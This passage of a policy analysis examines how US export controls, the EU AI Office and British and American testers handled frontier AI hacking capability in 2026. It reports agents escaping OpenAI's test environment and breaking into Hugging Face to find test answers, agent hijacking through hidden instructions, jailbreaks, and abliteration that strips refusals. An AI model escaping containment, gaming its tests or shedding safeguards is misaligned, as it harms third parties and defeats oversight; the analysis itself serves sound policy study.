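In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to sign off on is-informed letters. That is a reasonable answer for a letter under § 744.22, but it doesn't resolve the House members' question about § 4817. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and, when pressed on who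 had assessed the risk, pointed to CAISI. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, and with the report that the NSA was the agency that reviewed Amazon's findings.

Even a valid letter can require a licence only for something that counts as an export. Exports include sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to India.

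The legal dispute is therefore mostly about what "release" means. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. Companies have since relied on those opinions for the view that such use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

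### Weights, outputs and ordinary use

Suppose Heron's developer receives the same letter as Anthropic. A French engineer in its California office copies Heron's weights to a test machine. A customer in Lyon jailbreaks Heron and gets a working exploit. Another customer there asks Heron for help with a wedding speech. The letter would cover all three acts, but the legal argument for restricting each one is different.

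*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export control. Weights are the technology itself, so giving a foreign person, such as an engineer at the developer, access to them is probably a release under export-control rules. But customers never receive the weights of a closed model, so an order limited to weights would have restricted some of Anthropic's foreign staff and left Fable on sale.

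In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to many countries and created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Some lawyers treat the rule as repealed, while Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the category as still existing but not enforced. Either way, Commerce had abandoned the only public rule that came close to fitting this case. That rule covered only weights, so it would not have stopped customers from using a model online.

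The exploit is a harder case. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use other items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's answer if it would help someone build or use controlled hacking tools. Nobody would dispute that the customer in Lyon received the answer, but the government would have to say which controlled item it helps with, and Lutnick named none in his letter. He also restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers. To justify that, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous ones. The severity of Amazon's jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as technically, and Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would have been useful in court.

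The wedding speech is the example closest to what most customers do, and the one where the government's case is weakest. The customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. It says Commerce will probably argue from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers to gain some of that model's ability. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a wedding speech a release.

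The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover online use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign remote access to items under its regulations. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS's own advisory opinions suggest that the bill would give the bureau a power it lacks, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt about existing powers.

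Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for the order as Lutnick wrote it, because the order's practical effect depended almost entirely on controlling ordinary use. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce, through BIS, could have taken the more orderly route of defining the worrying technical features and publishing a temporary control under an existing category for new technologies. Every developer would then have known which models the control covered.

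On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government over the order in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore did not rule on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and BIS could send a similar letter to another developer.

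### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI received no such letter but held GPT-5.6 back at the government's request. It had shown officials the model and its launch plans before the limited release on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and told Axios that reviews of this kind were not sustainable. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

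The Center for American Progress argues that these events, together with the unpublished framework, amount to a licensing system. Step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A company needs a licence in practice if launching without officials' approval carries a serious risk of losing the product.
2. In June the government forced a frontier model off the market within hours, after its developer refused a request to withdraw it.
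3. Officials have said that they may use the same power against companies that avoid the voluntary scheme.
4. Developers can't afford that risk, so they wait for approval.
5. Developers of the most capable models therefore need a licence in practice, even though the executive order disclaims one.

The facts of the June shutdown are clear, but its legal basis is in doubt, so a developer willing to take the risk might launch anyway and expect to win in court. However, the Fable shutdown ended before any judge had ruled on it, and a company can lose many customers in that time. An open-ended ban was especially dangerous for Anthropic because it had already filed confidentially to go public.

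Kessler made the clearest link between the shutdown and the voluntary scheme. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer doesn't follow the path set out in the order, S&P Global reported. In June, an unnamed official had told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

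It is harder to show that developers wait because they fear an export order. OpenAI has not said so, and a company that sells to the government has other reasons to agree to a request. But Anthropic's behaviour after the settlement supports the argument. From 30 June it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, yet it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for more of its partners. Officials also kept sending companies lists of approved partners until at least mid-September.

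A defender of the administration could reply that this is a power to recall products, not to license them. Food regulators can have a contaminated product taken off the shelves, but grocers don't need their permission for each product they sell. Anthropic launched Fable without anyone's approval. Officials acted only after a report of a specific fault, and they lifted the order 18 days later, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. OpenAI agreed to a short delay while the government was still designing its process. An administration official said at the time that other companies' models did not exceed the threshold Mythos had set, so most developers could continue as before. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

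This describes what happened to Fable well, but it doesn't fit GPT-5.6. Officials saw a preview of that model and asked OpenAI to hold it back before any customer had used it. OpenAI delayed the general launch until they agreed, which is approval in advance. The critics' conclusion therefore seems right for the few most capable models, at least for the summer of 2026.

The arrangement may have fewer safeguards than a licensing system. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually find out the criteria, get a reason if it is refused, and appeal. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June gave no reason, and the main way to change the result was to negotiate with the people who had sent it. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous ones, with protection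 against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

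## The EU AI Office: inspection powers set in law

The European Union already has a law like the one Amodei called for. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can examine a frontier model, take it off the market and fine its developer. The developer has a right to reasons, a hearing and an appeal to a court. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, and they have been in force only since 2 August 2026. By early December, it had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions, which is the mildest of its powers.

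### Which models and which duties

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. Such abilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. The Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would pass that figure in 29 days.

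A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the office should often hear of a model well before its launch. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

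The threshold is a poor guide to hacking ability, since a model trained mostly on chemistry papers would cross it too. But a rough measure is enough, because the threshold only decides which developers have to look for dangers.

Under Article 55, these developers have four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
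- to protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack.

Together the duties cover cyber capability, safeguards and the developer's own security. They have applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how strong the protection has to be. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the AI Office and published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

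The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: "cyber offence", loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Suppose Heron's developer has signed. It first writes a framework that divides cyber capability into tiers and describes the precautions it will take at each. It then tests how much help a determined attacker could get from Heron. It brings in outside evaluators unless Heron is no riskier than a model already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and normally sends the office a report by launch day.

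The company has to name the kinds of attacker its security is intended to keep out, including dishonest insiders. If Heron is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its weights, the company has five days to send a first report. It has two days if the result is serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The company therefore sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. The office can object, but it starts from the company's account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

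The Code also has limited legal weight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments from July, removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes that open an EU law, following a code gives no presumption of compliance. Companies can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate, but the office can ask a signatory for more.

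### From a question to a fine

The Act sets out the powers, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure. In the order the office would normally use them, they are:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the company is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check that the company meets its duties | The legal basis, purpose and deadline; it can ask for more time |
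| Evaluation of the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Reasons for the request; it can object to the chosen experts |
| Request for safety measures | When an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | A hearing, normally with at least ten working days to respond; it can offer binding commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | When necessary and appropriate | The same |
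| Fine | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate | The preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, access to the file and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission's power to evaluate models is the biggest departure from the British and American arrangements. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the machines that run the model, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. Its decision must state what it wants and by when. The company must not impose technical limits that prevent a proper test. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do, so that it can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

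The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts, whom it chooses through an open call, from a standing list or from the Scientific Panel. To judge their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible but may be hard to apply, because most people who are good at attacking frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

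Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. The order could arrive about as suddenly as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but officials would have to give reasons and identify an apparent breach. Interim orders appear in the Commission's procedural rules but not in the Act's list of powers over models, so the first company to receive one may well challenge its legal basis.

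The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

A company facing a fine gets every document that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence unredacted, but they can't show it to the company. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

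The July amendments also let AI Office officials inspect companies on site. They can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. This power covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but only where the same company or group makes both the product and its underlying model. It doesn't cover models as such, and the recitals mention no change to the Commission's powers over models. The inspection power also applies only within the EU, while the leading American developers do most of their work in the United States. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now inspectors would have fewer rules to check.

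### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The office first used its powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the developers. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents (models working on their own) had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

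In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies over these break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office was asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

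The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed since, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a question that goes well beyond the two companies' past mistakes.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the office had got no further with OpenAI and Anthropic than requesting information, the first row of the table. That is quick for a competition case, but on AISI's estimate cyber capability nearly doubles in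 that time.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. The July amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this exemption.

The Act makes an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but this doesn't help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't cover an agent that escaped by accident.

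Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires a developer with a systemic-risk model on the market to address risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company's general arrangements for containing its agents are not exempt, even if the test itself is.

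Suppose a company sells Heron in France and is testing a successor, Heron 2, which escapes its test environment and damages a hosting firm in Lyon. If the company uses the same environment to test updates to Heron, the Commission can treat the escape as evidence that the company poorly manages the risks of a model on the market. If Heron 2 was a separate research project on separate machines, the exemption fits much better.

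OpenAI's case includes a model of the second kind. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report on the break-in attributes the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. Recital 97 supports both sides. It excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, but it also calls for systemic-risk models to be "always" subject to the relevant duties. If an internal model helps to write the code of a product on sale, it is hard to argue that the model is used only for research. For a model used only in experiments, the companies seem to have the better argument, because a recital can't override the exemption in Article 2(8).

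Timing may also protect OpenAI from a fine. Its models broke out in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a penalty can't cover conduct before 2 August, when that power took effect. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the weaknesses had continued after that date.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property. An agent that got into a company's network and left without doing damage might not count, even though an assessor would want to know about such a near miss.

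The answer will affect other developers too. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September. If the exemption is broad, the office will have little control during the period when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

### Where the office's reach ends

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Divided evenly, that is nine people for each of the Code's four risks, and they have to cover every developer above the threshold. AISI took five months to build one hard cyber range. Under the July amendments, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources", but the law leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Scientific Panel is also new and first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act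 scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

The office also lacks a partner like the NSA or GCHQ, because intelligence work is the responsibility of the EU's member states. It has to rely on what the 27 governments choose to share. Some may hesitate to put their best information in a file that a company's lawyers might later ask to see, although the procedural rules keep national authorities' confidential documents out of such files.

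The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't affect member states' own security powers. If a French intelligence service bought a special version of Heron for its own use, the office couldn't inspect that system. The Act would still cover the ordinary Heron, even if the army also subscribed to it.

Models that a company holds back from Europe are a bigger problem. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Heron is never on sale there, the office has no clear right to see it, although a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. Developers also have some leverage, because they can respond to a demand by withdrawing from the market. European banks and hospitals would then lose a tool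 for finding their own weaknesses, as they did when the US order cut off European users along with everyone else. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought that loss would leave European defenders weaker.

Finally, no developer needs the office's approval before a launch. Heron's maker can submit its report and start selling the model the same day, so officials who disagree with its judgment can only act afterwards. That may be good enough for a closed model, because the company can switch it off, but a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is almost impossible to recall.

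### A right to look

The AI Office has a legal right to access models, so it can insist on seeing one that a company would prefer to keep private. A developer can stop cooperating with AISI or CAISI after an embarrassing report, but it risks a fine if it refuses the Commission access for an evaluation. The Commission also decides what it needs to see and who does the testing. If a company updated a model under the same name, the office could demand the new version without waiting for the company to offer it.

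The AI Office's inspection powers probably also change how companies behave before the office uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to an office that could have demanded them. When those documents weren't enough, the office could send a formal request, whereas CAISI could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

But the office's legal right doesn't make it a better tester than AISI, which companies already give unreleased models without safeguards voluntarily. To evaluate a model, the AI Office has to consult a board of member states, give its reasons and set a deadline, and the company's lawyers will scrutinize the request. Engineers may also volunteer less information if they expect the evaluation to lead to a fine. The office could reduce this problem by accepting invitations to test early and saving its formal powers for companies that refuse. The Act encourages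 something similar by letting officials hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before they demand access.

American law could also hinder an inspection. Sharing a closed model's weights with foreign officials would probably count as an export, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it can impose a licence requirement overnight. If it sent Heron's developer a letter imposing one, the EU could fine the company for withholding the weights and the United States could penalise it for handing them over. The office could avoid most of that conflict by testing the model over the internet while the weights stay on American servers, though a broad enough letter would block that too.

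## Kimi K3: assessing a model anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Once the weights were public, governments could examine the model without anyone's permission, but nobody would be able to withdraw it. AISI and CAISI tested it together after the launch and published their results on 23 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

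### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI relied mainly on two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. CAISI explains that for each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of milestones the model achieves. The easiest are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the hardest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The Last Ones, built by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a company.

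Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable American models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over the whole network.

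Kimi K3's one success in ten on the range is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%, by the Wilson formula. At building complete exploits it had none in 41, for which the top of the interval is about 9%, so it was clearly behind the American models on that test. The one success on the range is still more worrying, because a criminal with a copy of the model can keep trying.

The testers called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and the range had its usual limits, such as the lack of defenders. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. For Kimi K3 the two differ little, since its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network.

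The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak exploit scores. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many requests for exploits, so a rival copying their answers would collect few examples of them. The two agencies did not explain the scores.

### CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek

CAISI had been testing Chinese models for almost a year by then. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

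That evaluation also covered dangers to the people using the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

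DeepSeek's own results placed its next big model, V4 Pro, about two months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On CAISI's overall ability scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher.

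This is a good use of a government tester, because buyers had only DeepSeek's word for how close it was. Government testing is less helpful when ministers use the results as advertising. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Buyers need results for the particular model, because its country of origin is a poor guide to its security.

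### Why nobody can take it back

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because customers reached it only through services the company could switch off. Moonshot has no such control over copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. The US government or the EU could forbid companies to host the model, but that wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy from using it.

Most safeguards fail once anyone can download a model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access. Refusals trained into a model are also weak protection, since anyone with the weights can often remove them by retraining the model or by abliteration, which identifies the internal activity associated with refusals and suppresses it.

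Attackers may not need to disable a model's safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking puzzles, but the testers got round this by asking again.

Running a downloaded model still takes powerful computers. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, but an attacker can rent the hardware. Using developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison.

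### What an assessor can still do

Public weights make testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't refuse access or supply a special version. But testers may not get full access until the weights are public, when it is too late to delay the release.

An assessor can then track how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which tells defenders roughly when to expect today's best hacking abilities without safeguards. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Other estimates are similar:

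- Lyptus Research put the gap in hacking ability at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.
- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured general ability.
- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, based their October estimate for Epoch AI on GLM-5.3.

These estimates use different tests and models, so the rise from AISI's figure to Epoch AI's doesn't show that the gap is widening again. The newest evidence points to a gap of about six months. On 8 December, AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on two new cyber ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the easier one in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither model completed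 Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Governments can turn such forecasts into warnings. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

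An assessor can also help software makers time their patches. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a government tester repeated this experiment with each new open-weight model, it could tell software makers how soon after publishing a repair they need to release the update.

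Persuasion may also work, even with developers abroad. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the partners used it in controlled environments. Two weeks is short, but a foreign assessor with useful results to offer might be able to join such a trial.

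### Outside the White House programme

On 4 August, officials told American developers that open-weight models fall outside the testing programme created under Executive Order 14409. The framework also says it does not restrict such models after release, according to Axios. Officials said they were considering adding open-weight models later, Mitchell reported.

The programme relies on goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Burak Oktenli makes a broader case for the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that users will modify an open-weight model in thousands of ways, so a test of the original could be out of date within days but still look like government approval. Reviews would also burden small American developers more than large ones. Open weights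 also help defenders, because researchers can inspect the model and a power company can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Oktenli would test high-risk systems as people use them, with their tools and network access.

Testing the original model is useful even though users can modify it, because the test shows the minimum that a skilled user can get out of it. That is a good reason to test before release, when the developer can still wait. Testing only systems in use would also miss private copies run by criminals. On competition, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese developers a "boost". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models near the frontier in hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", although OpenAI competes with such models.

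The exemption changes little for Chinese models, since their developers were unlikely to volunteer. It matters more for American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, which could have joined a voluntary programme. Including these companies would be worthwhile, but officials should consult them first. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the August briefings.

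The administration has considered other measures for Chinese models, including a trade blacklist, an official warning against their use, and making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. These could protect buyers from a badly secured model, but they wouldn't stop attackers from downloading it.

### How much time defenders get

On Heron's timetable, the government gets the model on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and everyone else on 22 October. If Lee and Barry's estimate holds, an equally capable open-weight model follows in six to seven months.

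The result depends on when those six to seven months start. If the open-weight developer learns by distilling Heron's public answers, the period starts at Heron's launch on 22 October. If it relies on its own research, delaying Heron doesn't slow it down, so the period starts on 1 September, when Heron could have gone on sale without the delay.

| Who can start repairs, and when | Days before the open model, if it depends on Heron's launch | Days before the open model, if it doesn't |
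|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners, 1 October | 203–233 | 151–182 |
| Everyone else, 22 October | 182–212 | 130–161 |
| Everyone, if Heron launches on 1 September without a review | 181–212 | 181–212 |

The partner stage gives partners 21 more days than everyone else. Most of their head start comes from the gap between open and closed models, which exists without any government programme. If the open-weight developer works independently, the review leaves other defenders with 51 fewer days than an immediate launch would have, and even partners with 30 fewer. The government's 30 days help defenders only if officials share what they find or the developer uses the time to improve Heron's safeguards.

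The table also holds only if attackers wait for an open-weight model. If they can jailbreak Heron on launch day, partners have a 21-day head start and everyone else has none. Another closed model may also catch up quickly. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI's tests showed GPT-5.5 close to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

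The gap may also be shorter for exploit development, the skill that matters most. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, at 57%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. If the gap is four months and the open-weight developer is independent, defenders outside the partner group would have only 71 days.

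Finally, an attacker may not need a model as good as Heron. The security company XBOW found that cheaper mid-level models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, could largely handle moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had failed six months earlier. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, as saying that cheap models given more time can "leapfrog the big frontier model".

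A low price helps an attacker only if the model can sometimes succeed. One attempt with an older Claude model cost AISI $85, which would buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But V4 Pro got stuck early on The Last Ones, and many of those attempts would probably fail at the same step. Kimi K3.1 Pro does sometimes succeed on AISI's new ranges, at a cost of about $42 per successful attack. Assessors therefore need to keep testing cheaper models as well as the newest ones, and to report what a successful attack costs.

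## The 2026 test escapes: checking developers' own security

Moonshot chose to give up control of Kimi K3 by publishing the weights, but developers of closed models lost control of theirs by accident in the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The escapes were failures of the developers' own security, which Britain and the United States had mostly left to the companies.

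### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software service inside it. They worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems, copied private code and gained administrator-level control of some of its computing.

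OpenAI described the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It blamed weak containment and the models' habit of pursuing a score by means nobody intended. A research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the break-in.

There had been warnings for weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported:

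| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a cyber test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the software service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
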